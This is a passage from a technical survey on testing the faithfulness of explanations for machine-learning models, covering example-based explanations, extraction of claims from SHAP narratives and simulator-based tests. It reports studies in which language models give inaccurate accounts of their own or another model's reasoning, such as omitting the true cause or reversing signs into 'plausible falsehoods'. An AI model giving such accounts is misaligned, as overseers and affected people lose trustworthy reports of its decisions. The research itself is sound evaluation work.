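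*This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (Nauta, Jutte and colleagues, 2020) studied this ambiguity in ProtoPNet, a network that classifies birds by comparing parts of a picture with stored patches. One patch from a spotted catbird looked green, so a person would probably search for something green, but the network matched it to a bird of another colour because of the dotted pattern.

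If the explanation includes the past case's label ("the lender approved this applicant"), a program can look that label up. The label would show that case 30, the nearest, was a refusal and so counted against the decision, but not whether income or postcode made the cases similar.

Highlighting the part that matters makes a stronger claim. If an explanation cites the applicant with an income of 38 "because of the income", a program can raise that income to 70 and confirm that the case drops out of the vote, then change the postcode instead and confirm that it stays in. With pictures, a highlighted beak does not show whether its colour or its shape matters. Nauta, Jutte and colleagues addressed this by altering the hue, saturation, contrast, shape or texture of the whole picture and recording how far the network's similarity score fell. The method needs no human judgement, and it produces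 a claim, such as "texture matters and hue does not", that another program could test on new pictures. *This Looks Like Those* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) instead shows several patches for each prototype so that people can see what they have in common, which may help a reader but gives a program no statement to check.

The most complete option is to state the similarity rule, such as "the lender finds the three past applicants with the nearest incomes and follows the majority". A program can apply this rule to thousands of applicants and compare the past applicants it selects with those the lender selects. A rule based on postcodes would fail whenever matching by postcode selected different past applicants from matching by income. A wrapper box probably has no such short rule, because its distances combine many learned numbers, but the tester could still measure how often an approximate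 rule selects the same past cases.

*Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors (2025)* argues that even the neighbours can be too complex to interpret when there are many features. It instead uses feature-based reasons, such as sets of features that guarantee the classifier's output. These are easier to check, but they don't show which cases the classifier used.

### Scoring a list

The simplest score is the share of an explainer's top *k* cases that are also in the reference list. For influence, a program can compute the rank correlation between the explainer's scores and the effects of removing each case. With the three-neighbour lender, removing 38 or 45 lowers the share of votes for approval from two thirds to one third, and removing any other case leaves it unchanged. Two explainers that rank all five cases would score as follows:

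| Explainer's ranking | Overlap with consulted cases (top three) | Rank correlation with removal effects |
|---|---|---|
| 30, 38, 45, 20, 60 | 3/3 | 0.29 |
| 38, 45, 60, 30, 20 | 2/3 | 0.87 |

The first perfectly describes what the lender consulted, and the second describes influence as well as a strict ranking can. Its score cannot reach 1 because the removal effects contain ties. A tester who doesn't say in advance which meaning applies could judge either one to be better.

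Overlap also depends on training set size. Three random cases from five would match 60% of the reference on average, so the second explainer's 2/3 is barely better than chance. For lists of 20 from the 60,000 training digits that Barshan and colleagues used, chance overlap is about 0.03%. Their overlap of 1.3% to 2.7% was therefore well above chance, although the lists had little in common.

Near-duplicates can distort both scores. If there is a second approved applicant with an income of 38, the lender consults the applicant with an income of 30 and both applicants with 38. Removing any single case then leaves the decision unchanged, although removing both applicants with 38 would reverse it. If an explainer can name only one of those two and the reference names the other, it loses a point even though they are effectively the same case. A program can avoid this by grouping near-identical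 cases before scoring, but the tester has to decide how similar they must be.

Scoring examples as a set handles repetition better than scoring them one at a time. Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026), in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, score a set of examples by how much more uncertain the model becomes about an input without them. This favours varied sets, since a second copy of an example adds little information. Nematov and colleagues also select for variety, after finding that the four most influential training messages for a spam text were nearly the same.

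Varied examples help readers but can conflict with faithfulness. If a nearest-neighbour classifier flagged a text because of four almost identical messages, the correct list of examples is repetitive, and an explainer that replaced three of them with more varied ones would name cases that had no vote. Rewarding similarity to the input can also favour unfaithful explanations. *The Susceptibility of Example-Based Explainability Methods to Class Outliers (2024)* defines an explainer's relevance as the average similarity between its examples and the input. A program can compute this for any model, but an explainer could get the highest possible score by searching the training data for similar cases and ignoring the model.

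## Natural-language explanations: turning sentences into checkable statements

A program can look up a past case or run a model on a changed input, but to check a sentence it must first identify the claims in it. The most direct way to automate the check is to extract the claims from the text, put them in a fixed format and compare them with what the tester knows about the model.

### Four sentences about one refusal

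The toy lender refuses the applicant with an income of 35 and a debt of 6. Suppose that four explainers give different reasons, and that a program turns each reason into a condition:

| Explanation | Extracted condition | True of this applicant? | Does it guarantee a refusal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Your income is below 40" | Income under 40 | Yes | Yes |
| "Your income is below 50" | Income under 50 | Yes | No |
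| "Your debt is too high" | Debt over 10 | No | Yes |
| "You have weak finances" | None | Cannot tell | Cannot tell |

Only the first explanation is correct. The second is true of the applicant but wrong about the rule, because the lender approves someone with an income of 45 and a debt of 6. The third is right that a debt above the limit of 10 always leads to a refusal, but this applicant's debt is within the limit. The program therefore has to test an explanation against both the applicant and the rule. It also has to take the limit of 10 from the lender's rule, since the explanation doesn't give one.

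The explanation "Your income is below 38" would pass both tests, although 38 is not the lender's threshold. With a white-box model, the program can catch this error by comparing 38 with the threshold in the rule.

"Weak finances" contains nothing the program can compare. A generous tester could read it as "income under 40 or debt over 10", but that is true of everyone the lender refuses, so the explanation would pass both tests without being informative to the applicant. Recording that the program cannot check the explanation is more honest.

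Most published pipelines record only which features a text mentions and whether each one counted for or against the outcome, so they would score "below 40" and "below 50" the same.

### Extracting rank, sign and value

Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens (2024), in *How good is my story?*, built a pipeline for checking stories that language models write from SHAP values:

1. They trained random forests to predict football awards, credit risk and whether students would pass, and computed SHAP values for 20 cases from each dataset.
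2. For each case, they gave a language model a table of the four features with the largest SHAP values and asked for a story of about ten sentences. The table also listed each feature's value and average.
3. A second language model, the extractor, read the story and a list of the forest's features, but not the SHAP table. For each feature in the story, it returned the feature's rank by importance, its sign (whether it raised or lowered the prediction) and its value, if the story gave one. It also returned any assumption about why the feature mattered.
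4. A program compared the ranks, signs and values with the table.

The program scores ranks, signs and values separately, using the same formula for each:

accuracy = *C*/(*n* − *m*)

Here *n* is the number of features that the extractor found in the story, *m* is the number for which it found no entry of the relevant kind, and *C* is the number of correct entries. Suppose a story covers four features, gets every sign right, swaps the top two ranks, and states two values, one of them wrong. Its sign accuracy is 4/4, its rank accuracy is 2/4 and its value accuracy is 1/2. Because swapping two adjacent ranks can lower rank accuracy this much, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues advise caution in interpreting it.

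The extractor, GPT-4o, was tested on deliberately faulty stories and on stories written by people. To produce the faulty stories, the SHAP values were shuffled among the features before the table was given to the first model. The pipeline found a rank or sign error in all 60 of these stories. It also flagged 8 of the 60 human-written stories, and inspection showed that seven of the eight contained real mistakes or ambiguous wording. That left one false alarm among 53 correct stories. The result on the faulty stories is weaker than it looks. Shuffling four values usually misplaces several of them and the pipeline had to detect only one, so an extractor could pass this test and still miss the error in a story that has just one.

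On unaltered tables, the four language models had average sign accuracies of 96% to nearly 100% and rank accuracies of 82% to 98%. The human writers scored about 97% on signs and 94% to 97% on ranks. The models' rank accuracy fell to between 64% and 80% with a short prompt that did not explain what to emphasise.

Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues then reversed the order of importance and flipped every sign in the table. A story that followed the altered table would almost always contradict the original one, so they expected a sign accuracy of about 4% against the original, but they measured between 15% and 31%. The models had apparently changed some implausible signs back, most often for students' past failures. A model that does this is unreliable when the system being explained has learned something odd, which is when an explanation matters most.

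Comparing whole texts would have missed most of this. The researchers also measured how similar each story was to a human-written one, using a model that converts texts into lists of numbers. Reversing the ranks and signs lowered the average cosine similarity, which was about 0.92 to 0.93, by at most 0.011.

### Audits of newer systems

*Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens, 2026) applied the same formula to explanations of unfavourable decisions about credit, promotion, remedial classes and law school admission. Five language models each explained 100 decisions from each of four datasets, using the three features with the largest SHAP values. The extractor came from a different company than the models that wrote the texts. A manual check of 100 texts found that the extractor made one mistake on each of six texts and none on the rest.

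| Model | Values correct | Signs correct | Ranks correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 98.6% | 92.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 94.4% | 90.6% |
| Mistral Large | 95.0% | 89.7% | 80.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.5% | 71.2% | 72.5% |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9% | 76.2% | 72.8% |

In 86% of the sign errors, a model presented a feature that had helped the person as a reason for the decision against them. Van den Bulck and colleagues call such errors "plausible falsehoods". For example, according to the SHAP values, one to five years of work experience always counted in an employee's favour. GPT-4o mini reversed this in 37 of 39 cases, on the grounds that longer experience suggests commitment.

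Such errors can affect some groups more than others even when the language model does not use group membership. In that dataset, 53% of women and 26% of men had one to five years of experience. GPT-4o mini got the sign of the most important feature right for 37% of women and 70% of men. Its accuracy hardly changed when the researchers told it that young employees were older, which suggests that the employees' other characteristics were the cause. A tester who reports only average accuracy would miss the difference between groups.

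Language models had even more trouble in a system that Pratama and Tseng (2026) describe in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*. They combined SHAP and LIME scores for a credit model and passed the four strongest factors to phi-2, a small language model from 2023. They then defined three checks that a program could run on the text:

- Membership: every feature in the text was among the factors supplied.
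- Direction: the text gives each feature the right sign.
- Coverage: the text mentions the strongest factor.

Pratama and Tseng report one case in detail, in which phi-2's explanation failed all three checks. An applicant with an income of $92,000 had asked to borrow the same amount, and the credit model put the probability of default at 94%. The size of the loan was by far the strongest factor, but phi-2 left it out. It attributed the risk to the applicant's age, income and plan to start a venture, all of which had lowered the risk according to the scores. Age was not among the four factors phi-2 had received. The prompt had given the direction of each factor and listed the kinds of statement to avoid. Pratama and Tseng stress that one case cannot establish a failure rate, but it does show that instructions alone don't guarantee a faithful text. They recommend replacing any text that fails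 the checks with a fixed template.

Another option is to correct the text. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) describes a system that extracts ranks, signs and values, reports any mismatch with the SHAP table, and uses this feedback to revise the text. The system can fix only the errors that its extractor detects, so a tester should score the final text with a different extractor.

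### When the text matches a wrong attribution

All of these checks compare the text with an attribution, and Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues state that they assume the SHAP table is correct. If the table is wrong, an accurate summary of it will be wrong too. For the linear score 3*a* − 2*b* + 0*c* at the point (1, 2, 5), the faulty explainer in the earlier example returned the attribution (4, −1, 2). A story in which *c* raised the score would match that attribution even though the model ignores *c*, and a story that correctly left *c* out could lose marks.

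Pan, Meng and Suk (2026), in *Distilling Black-Box Machine Learning into a Small, Self-Explaining Language Model*, measured how far text and truth can come apart. They trained a small language model to estimate how much a student would benefit from advanced mathematics courses and to explain the estimate. It learned from a statistical estimator whose outputs they had split into an average, a contribution from each important feature and an unexplained remainder. Their audit has four layers:

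1. The numbers add up, the text gives each cited feature's value and contribution, and every number in the text comes from the decomposition.
2. The cited features are the ones that matter.
3. The recommended decision is right.
4. The model does not recommend the courses to students they would harm.

On real data, the text of 98.8% of the explanations matched its decomposition. Real data cannot show which features matter, so Pan and colleagues also ran simulations with 21 features, only three of which changed a student's benefit. When the language model learned from the true benefits, it never cited an irrelevant feature. When it learned from a realistic estimator, an average of 26% of the features it cited were irrelevant, though this share varied widely across the five repetitions. The text matched its decomposition 99.8% of the time in both conditions. In one scenario, the model recommended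 the courses to every simulated student they would harm.

The 26% does not measure unfaithfulness to the estimator. The estimator's own decompositions cited irrelevant features 25% of the time, so the estimator may have relied on those features. If it did, an explanation that named them would be faithful to the estimator but wrong about students. The text check also doesn't show how the small language model reached its estimate, because it only compares the text with a decomposition written by the same model.

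Pratama and Tseng's audited credit system has a related problem because it averaged SHAP and LIME. The two methods shared eight of their ten most important features, but the feature LIME ranked first was only eleventh in SHAP's ranking. When a written explanation doesn't match the average, the tester cannot be sure whether the explanation or the average misdescribes the credit model.

A white-box model removes this doubt because the tester can compare the text with the model's reasoning. Ramani, Arora and colleagues (2026) came close to this in *DISSOLVR*, a model that predicts how well chemicals dissolve by adding up the results of many explicit rules. A language model receives SHAP values and paths through the decision trees, writes an explanation and checks its own text against this evidence. Twenty-two chemists rated the quality of the explanations at 3.75 out of 5 on average, but this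 measures plausibility rather than faithfulness. The researchers also ran the same prompts on an untrained copy of the model, and a language model rated the agreement between the two sets of explanations at only 1.83 out of 5. The explanations therefore depend on the evidence supplied, which is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. A program could go further by extracting each feature and threshold from the text and checking whether they appear in the tree paths.

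### Comparing the reasons given with measured effects

Testers can also do without an attribution by changing the input and measuring what happens. Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, did this for language models that explain their own answers to multiple-choice questions. An auxiliary language model lists the concepts in a question, such as a patient's age or symptoms, and rewrites the question with one concept changed or removed. The researchers collect 50 responses to each version and calculate two quantities for each concept:

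- The causal effect is how far the distribution of answers moves when the concept changes. They measure this with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical, and average it over the changes.
- The explanation-implied effect is the share of explanations that present the concept as a reason. The auxiliary model makes this judgement.

Faithfulness is the correlation between the two across a question's concepts. One question describes a rich man and a low-income man helping with a bake sale and asks which of them is incompetent. GPT-4o gave these results:

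| Concept | Causal effect | Share of explanations citing it |
|---|---|---|
| What each man was doing | 0.03 | 1.00 |
| The event they had signed up for | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Their wealth | 0.64 | 0.00 |

The correlation between these columns is −0.5. Matton and colleagues report −0.34 because they fit one statistical model to all the questions, so the estimate for each question also uses data from the others. GPT-4o nearly always answered that it could not tell, and explained that the question was ambiguous. When the researchers removed the mention of the men's wealth, it often chose the man who had asked for help. The mention of wealth had therefore contributed to its "could not tell" answers, but its explanations never included this.

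Across 30 questions about social bias, the faithfulness scores were 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 0.62 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.56 for GPT-4o. On 30 medical questions, they were 0.50, 0.30 and 0.34, in the same order. These models are now old, and the uncertainty ranges overlap too much to rank them. The patterns for individual concepts are more useful. For example, on one medical question, the patient's mental state had the largest effect on Claude's answers but appeared in none of its explanations, while the patient's vital signs had little effect and appeared in all of them.

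The method tests which concepts an explanation cites, not the details of its claims about them. For the toy lender, "income below 40" and "income below 50" would both count as citing income. The method can also miss overlapping reasons. When an applicant fails on both income and debt, each would have a measured effect of zero, because changing one alone does not reverse the refusal.

The rewriting step adds errors. When Matton and colleagues asked the auxiliary model to swap two people's races, it once swapped their genders as well. When asked to remove a patient's gender, it changed "man" but left "he". In another question, it listed the reason for a visit and the symptoms as separate concepts, although they were the same. None of this can happen with the toy lender, because a program can change one field of an application and leave the others alone. Researchers can come closer to this control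 with language models by planting a rule over named fields, as in *Pando*.

### Paraphrase and vagueness

With a white-box model, the program still has to interpret the text. Paraphrase is the easiest part. The manual checks suggest that language models reliably map different wordings to the same entry when the list of features is short, though they occasionally make extraction errors.

A restricted format avoids most of these errors. *Explaining Process, Instrument and Data-Path Causes in Plain Language* (2026) describes a system that explains incidents to operators, in which a language model must return the cause, an explanation and a recommended next check in separate fields. A program tests the reply against six rules and shows a fixed template if the reply breaks any of them. One rule requires every number in the explanation to match a number in the incident's data, allowing for rounding.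 On its own, this rule would accept "your income is 6 and your debt is 35", because both numbers are in the application. The program must also check which feature each number belongs to.

The stricter the format, the less a test can show about free text. If the program checks only the fields and people read the sentences next to them, the test misses mistakes in the sentences. In the extreme case, the explainer only fills in a template and produces no free text to test.

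Statements too vague to check should be marked "uncheckable". Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues' formula treats vagueness inconsistently. It doesn't penalize a story for omitting a feature's value, but it may count an error when the story leaves a feature's sign unclear. If vague statements are left out of the score, however, an explainer can avoid errors by being vague. For example, if nine explanations out of ten say "weak finances" and the tenth correctly says "income below 40", the accuracy is 100%, so the tester should also report that the program could check only 10% of the explanations.

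Alternatively, the tester can require every explanation to include a feature, a direction and a threshold. This makes every explanation checkable, but an explainer that has correctly identified income as the reason must then also give a threshold, which may be a guess.

### Omissions and additions

Accuracy scores don't measure what a text leaves out. In the formula above, *n* counts only the features in the story, so a story that describes one feature correctly and omits three gets a perfect score. Van den Bulck and colleagues therefore separately report the share of the top three features that each text mentions, which averaged between 94% and 99.9%. *NEURON* (2026), which presents a system for explaining clinical predictions, reports a "SHAP-mass coverage" of 0.942. This score gives more credit for mentioning features with larger SHAP values.

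Such scores cover only the features in the list they are based on. The four factors that Pratama and Tseng gave phi-2 accounted for 72% of the total attribution on average, so phi-2 never received the factors behind the remaining 28%. In a third of the student cases that Van den Bulck and colleagues studied, all three features in the table had counted in the student's favour. An accurate account of those features could not have explained the decision against the student, and two of the language models instead presented strengths as weaknesses.

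With a white-box model, the tester can use a richer reference that lists every condition the applicant failed. For an income of 35 and a debt of 12, the explanation "your income is below 40" is true, and an income that low guarantees a refusal, but the explanation covers only one of the two failed conditions. A restricted format could require a verdict on every input, such as "income failed, debt passed, postcode not used". This works for three inputs, but a list of fifty would be unreadable. The explanation would have to leave some inputs out, and the tester would have to decide which omissions matter.

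Added claims are harder to judge. "Your income is below 40, and people on low incomes often miss payments" makes one claim about the lender and another about borrowers. We can check only the first against the lender's rule. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues tried to score such additions by perplexity, which measures how unlikely a language model finds a text. When they rewrote 47 extracted assumptions by hand to make them less reasonable, perplexity rose for 42. But on stories written from the reversed tables, it fell for some models. They suspect that those models had generated plausible reasons for false claims, which perplexity cannot detect.

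Pan and colleagues prevented additions by allowing only stock phrases derived from the estimator, such as "lower socioeconomic status is associated with larger benefits". This keeps unsupported mechanisms out of the text but removes the context that makes a story more helpful than a table. Marking background claims as uncheckable keeps the context and takes little work, but false background claims then carry no penalty.

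Some additions concern the predictive model, and a tester can check those against a white-box reference. In the student data, several language models cited poor health as a reason for the decision, although the prompt stated that the predictive model had not used health. A program with a list of the predictive model's inputs can reject "your health counted against you", but not "poor health makes it harder to concentrate", which is a claim about students that a reader would probably take as a reason for the decision. The tester has to decide in advance whether to count such hints as claims about the predictive model.

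### Causal wording and levels of detail

"The lender refused you because your income is low" could mean that a low income guarantees a refusal or that a higher income would have led to approval. For an applicant with an income of 35 and a debt of 12, only the first is true. A program can test both claims on a white-box model, but someone still has to work out which one the explainer meant. A restricted format can remove this ambiguity by making the explainer choose between "this was enough for a refusal" and "changing this would have led to approval", although the wording is less natural.

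A third reading, that low incomes cause people to default, is about the world, and even full access to the lender can't settle it. These readings are easy to confuse, as with the credit model, which made little direct use of applicants' past defaults but relied heavily on a loan grade that already reflected them. Pratama and Tseng point out that an explanation that left out the defaults could describe the model accurately and still mislead the applicant. A richer reference would have to include how the inputs affect one another, which the tester would have to learn from evidence outside the model.

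True explanations can also differ in detail. "Your income is too low", "your income is below 40" and "you needed an income of 40 and a debt of at most 10, and your income was 5 short" are all correct. As with attributions, comparing each one with a single reference explanation would penalise correct answers that differ from it. The program can instead test each statement for truth and score the amount of detail separately. The tester must then decide how much detail is enough, and an applicant and an auditor may want different amounts.

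Some correct summaries of a model's behaviour don't appear anywhere in the model. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (2026) gives the example of a decision tree that learns the boundary *y* = *x*. The tree can test only one feature at a time, so it approximates the diagonal with many small rules. If *x* is income and *y* is debt, "you were refused because your debt is greater than your income" describes the tree's behaviour very well, but no rule in the tree compares the two. A program that looks for the explanation among the rules would reject it, while one that tests it on many applicants would find it almost always right. The tester can accept both rules and summaries by adding such summaries to the reference, but someone has to think of them first.

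A richer reference can also take a long time to compute, because deriving explanations can involve NP-hard problems even for rule-based models (*On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations*, 2025). For a small white-box model, the computation is manageable.

Ordinary code should do the comparison wherever possible. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) cites work by Bona and colleagues in which language-model judges agreed with people about broad qualities of a text but were weaker at verifying numbers. Once an extractor has returned "income under 50", a few lines of code can compare 50 with 40 without another language model.

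## Tests in which a second model uses the explanation

A tester can give the explanation to a reader and measure what the reader learns from it, instead of extracting claims from the text. The reader, called a simulator, is usually another language model. It receives the explanation and a new input, and predicts what the explained model will output. A program then runs the explained model on that input and compares the prediction with the actual output. The simulator interprets phrases such as "your income was a little low", so the tester doesn't have to define them in advance. The same test works for explanations in any format.

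### Why the score needs a baseline

Suppose a simulator reads the explanation "your income is below 40", predicts the toy lender's decisions on 100 new applicants and gets 92 right. It might have got 80 right without the explanation, because it knows that lenders tend to refuse people with low incomes. Only the other 12 are due to the explanation. The basic score is therefore

gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

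A negative gain means that the explanation misled the simulator.

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) describes the usual procedure. In the first phase, the simulator sees the original input, the model's answer to it and the new input. In the second, it also sees the explanation. Both phases include the original answer because most explanations reveal it ("we refused the loan because..."). If the simulator learned the answer only in the second phase, the explanation would get credit for revealing it.

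### Functions with a known structure

The gain can be measured on any model, but a model with a known structure lets the tester see what an explanation left out. Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2023), in *FIND*, built a benchmark of 2,275 small functions for this purpose. Language models had to work out what each function did by choosing inputs and reading the outputs, without seeing the code. There were three types:

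- The 1,000 numeric functions include straight lines and waves. Some add noise or return random values within some interval.
- The 1,000 string functions do things like reversing a word or replacing a letter, and 70% of them combine several operations.
- The 275 word functions either rate how closely a word relates to a topic or look up a fact, such as a country's capital. Of the 75 that look up facts, 50 have an exception, such as returning "undefined" for countries in South America.

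The word functions are not quite white-box models, because a language model, Vicuna-13B, carries them out by following instructions. It gave the right answer for about 91% of the facts the researchers checked.

For functions on numbers and strings, the interpreting models had to write code that reproduced the function, and a program ran that code on test inputs. For functions on strings and words, they also had to describe the function in a sentence or two. A second language model read each description and chose which of three input-output examples came from the function. Random guessing would be right a third of the time.

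GPT-4, the best interpreter in 2023, wrote successful code for 33% of the numeric functions and 23% of the string functions when it had no starting examples. Yet its descriptions of the string functions scored 82% on the multiple-choice test, which is lenient because the two wrong options come from other functions. If a function reverses a word and then changes one letter, the incomplete description "reverses the word" will often be enough to pick out the right example.

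The interpreters also missed nearly all the exceptions in the fact functions, probably because they tried too few inputs. This hardly affected their scores, since only two of the ten test questions for each of these functions involved the exception. Scores were even slightly higher on functions with exceptions than on those without. Newer models would probably find more of the exceptions, but this would barely raise their scores on a test with so few questions about them.

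Comparing descriptions directly was no stricter. When Schwettmann and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether a description agreed with the correct one, it treated "transportation" and "road transportation" as the same.

They also tested the simulator by giving it the correct descriptions. An ordinary Vicuna-13B chose the right example only 35% to 40% of the time, so it would have made even correct descriptions look worthless. A version trained for the task scored between 96% and nearly 100%, although its training data included correct descriptions of the benchmark's functions.

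Any tester with a white-box model can add this control. Suppose a simulator is right 70% of the time with no explanation, 80% with the explainer's explanation and 90% with the correct one. The explainer's explanation then gives this simulator half the improvement that the correct one gives. Without the 90% figure, the tester could not tell whether the remaining errors came from the explainer or the simulator.

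### Describing how two classifiers differ

*VERBA* (Doda, Javaji and Zhu, 2025) used simulation to score descriptions of how two classifiers differ. The classifiers in each pair had accuracies within five percentage points of each other but gave different outputs for many inputs. A language model received a sample of inputs with both classifiers' outputs and described where the classifiers differed. The simulator, Llama 3.3 70B, then received the description, some new inputs and one classifier's outputs, and predicted the other classifier's outputs.

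In one experiment, the language model also received the text of the classifiers, such as the conditions in a decision tree. For pairs of trees that disagreed on 20% to 25% of inputs, GPT-4o's descriptions led to these accuracies:

| Dataset | Tree text supplied? | All inputs | Inputs where the trees agree | Inputs where they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood donors | No | 77% | 81% | 63% |
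| Blood donors | Yes | 88% | 92% | 73% |
| Diabetes | No | 82% | 95% | 54% |
| Diabetes | Yes | 91% | 98% | 77% |
| Cars | No | 73% | 79% | 52% |
| Cars | Yes | 85% | 89% | 70% |

Doda and colleagues did not report how the simulator did without a description. They compared their results with random guessing, which is too weak a baseline. The trees agree on 75% to 80% of all inputs, so a simulator could be right that often by copying the outputs it was shown. GPT-4o's descriptions did about as well as copying when the tree text was left out, and clearly better when it was included.

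Averaging the last two columns gives a fairer comparison, since copying would score 100% in one and 0% in the other, for an average of 50%. With GPT-4o's descriptions, the simulator averages between 65% and 75% when GPT-4o had not seen the tree text, and between 79% and 88% when it had. So the simulator could partly predict where the trees differed even when GPT-4o had seen only examples. Some of this ability may have come from the simulator's own knowledge of, say, diabetes, and a run without the descriptions would be needed to measure how much.

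Supplying the weights of logistic regressions and small neural networks helped much less, typically by three to five points if at all. A description can repeat a tree's conditions almost word for word, but turning weights into a statement about behaviour takes some calculation. The researchers scored only the predicted outputs. They could also have checked the thresholds in each description against the trees, which would have made this a white-box check.

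### Language models explaining their own answers

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* applied the test, with a baseline, to 18 language models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which newer models have since overtaken. It worked as follows:

1. A model read a short profile, such as a patient's, answered a two-way question about it and explained the answer.
2. The researchers picked a similar case. For most of the datasets, this was another real record that differed in at most two features.
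3. Five simulators predicted the model's answer to the second case, first without the explanation and then with it.
4. The model answered the second case, and a program marked the predictions.

There were 1,000 pairs of cases from each of seven datasets, on subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas for self-driving cars. Since a simulator that is already right most of the time has little room to improve, the researchers divided the gain by the largest gain possible:

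normalized gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For Claude Opus 4.5, the explanations raised the simulators' average accuracy from 74.0% to 81.4%. That is 7.4 points out of a possible 26, or a normalized gain of 28%. All 18 models had positive gains, from 11% for the smallest Qwen 3 model to 37% for Gemma 3 4B. Normalized gain becomes unstable when the baseline is very high. If a simulator gets 98 cases out of 100 right without the explanation, one more correct answer produces a normalized gain of 50%.

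Results varied widely around these averages. The normalized gain was 43% on diabetes but only 6% on the moral dilemmas, where some models' explanations made predictions worse. Gemma 3 12B's gain there was −30%. In a closer look at ten models, all five simulators made the wrong prediction after reading between 6% and 15% of each model's explanations. In one such case, GPT-5.2 let a car drive on and kill four men instead of swerving and killing four women, and explained that it preferred not to take active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

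Some errors were unavoidable because language models do not always give the same answer twice. The researchers estimated that the best possible simulator, which always predicts the model's most common answer, would have scored 78% for Qwen3-32B. The measured score was 36%, so randomness accounts for only part of the shortfall.

### How much of the gain is specific to the model

The gains are harder to interpret because, without an explanation, the simulators predicted too often that the model's second answer would differ from its first. When the model in fact repeated its answer, they wrongly predicted a change 17% to 39% of the time, depending on the simulator. Explanations reduced this to between 12% and 20%. Perhaps any text that argued for the original answer would have reduced these errors, whether or not it described the model's reasons.

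To find out, the researchers replaced each explanation with one by a model from another family that had given the same answer. They did this for the three strongest models in each family:

| Model family | Normalized gain with own explanations | With other models' explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
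| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

The models' own explanations were better in every family, and the differences were statistically significant. But about nine tenths of the gain remained when a different model wrote the explanation. So another capable model, without knowing how the first one reached its answer, could have written most of what helped the simulators.

In one example from the remaining tenth, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2 emphasised the employee's short time at the company, while Claude cited low pay, a junior position, age and education. The two models disagreed about a similar employee with longer service and more education. All five simulators predicted each model's answer correctly when given that model's explanation and incorrectly when given the other's.

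*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* attributes the advantage to privileged self-knowledge, meaning that a model knows things about its own decisions that an outsider cannot see. A weaker assumption would also explain the result. A model that generally gives a lot of weight to length of service will tend to mention it in explanations and rely on it in the next case. Its explanation could reveal this tendency without correctly reporting what decided the first case.

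The positive result also doesn't hold in every study. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) gave five simulators, from Gemma-3-12B to Opus 4.8, a transcript of a model's behaviour, with or without the model's explanation. Explanations from two Qwen models did not help. Training the Qwen models made their explanations helpful only to the weaker simulators. The stronger simulators did worse, because the trained models made confident, specific claims that were often wrong. The paper suggests that the different tasks may explain the disagreement with the earlier study.

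### The simulator affects the score

A large gain can also reflect a weak simulator. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Gemini 3 Flash was right 79% of the time without explanations and gained 5 percentage points from them, while Qwen3-32B started at 65% and gained 12. The ranking of models by how helpful their explanations were was mostly the same across simulators, so comparisons between explainers are safer to rely on than the size of any one gain.

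The choice of baseline can change how models rank by gain. In a further test on the Qwen 3 family, the researchers removed the first case and the model's answer from the baseline's input. The smallest model, which had the lowest gain in the main experiment, now had the highest. It gave nearly the same answer to every case in a dataset, so a simulator could predict most of its behaviour from one answer, regardless of the explanation.

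### Running the explanation as code

A tester can avoid the simulator's quirks by requiring the explainer to state its rule as code. Garnelo and Czarnecki (2026), in *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction*, did this with Claude Opus 4.6. They gave it 160 labelled points on a plane and asked it to label 40 more, explain how it had done so and write its rule as a formula. There were 20 such tasks, with patterns such as circles, stripes and spirals. A program evaluated each formula across the plane and drew the boundary that it implied, and the researchers compared the boundary and the predictions with the true pattern:

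| Do the predictions match the pattern? | Does the stated rule match it? | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 6 |
| Yes | No | 4 |
| No | No | 10 |

The four tasks in the middle row are the clearest evidence of unfaithful explanations, because the model labelled most of the points correctly but stated a rule that would have labelled many of them differently. The last row is harder to interpret because a model can apply a wrong rule and describe it accurately, in which case both its predictions and its explanation will differ from the true pattern. A better test of faithfulness would run each formula on the 40 points and count how often its label matches the model's. This needs no simulator or human judgement, because a program can read both the labels and the formula.

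Even perfect agreement would not show that the model had used the formula. In a separate experiment on the same patterns, Claude Opus 4.6 and a nearest-neighbour classifier predicted the same label at 91% of points. If a model labels points by looking at the examples around them, its predictions on circular data will form a rough circle. "Points inside the circle are blue" would then predict its labels well, even though the model never identified a circle.

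### What a good prediction can and cannot show

A gain in the simulator's accuracy shows that an explanation contains information about the model's behaviour that the simulator lacked and could use. It doesn't show that the stated reason produced that behaviour, since a simulator can match the model's outputs without matching its reasoning.

A simulator can predict well from a wrong reason, such as "you live in the north" when location tracks income, and badly from a true one. For example, a simulator that has read "your income is below 40", the true reason for one refusal, will probably expect the lender to approve someone with an income of 60 and a debt of 12. The lender refuses that person because of the debt, a part of the rule that the explanation left out.

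Real test cases make the first error harder to detect because they preserve the correlations that make a wrong reason look right. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* used real records because artificial changes can produce impossible people, such as a patient in her thirties who went through menopause after 40. A tester with a white-box model can report results for realistic and artificial inputs separately.

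### Choosing the test inputs

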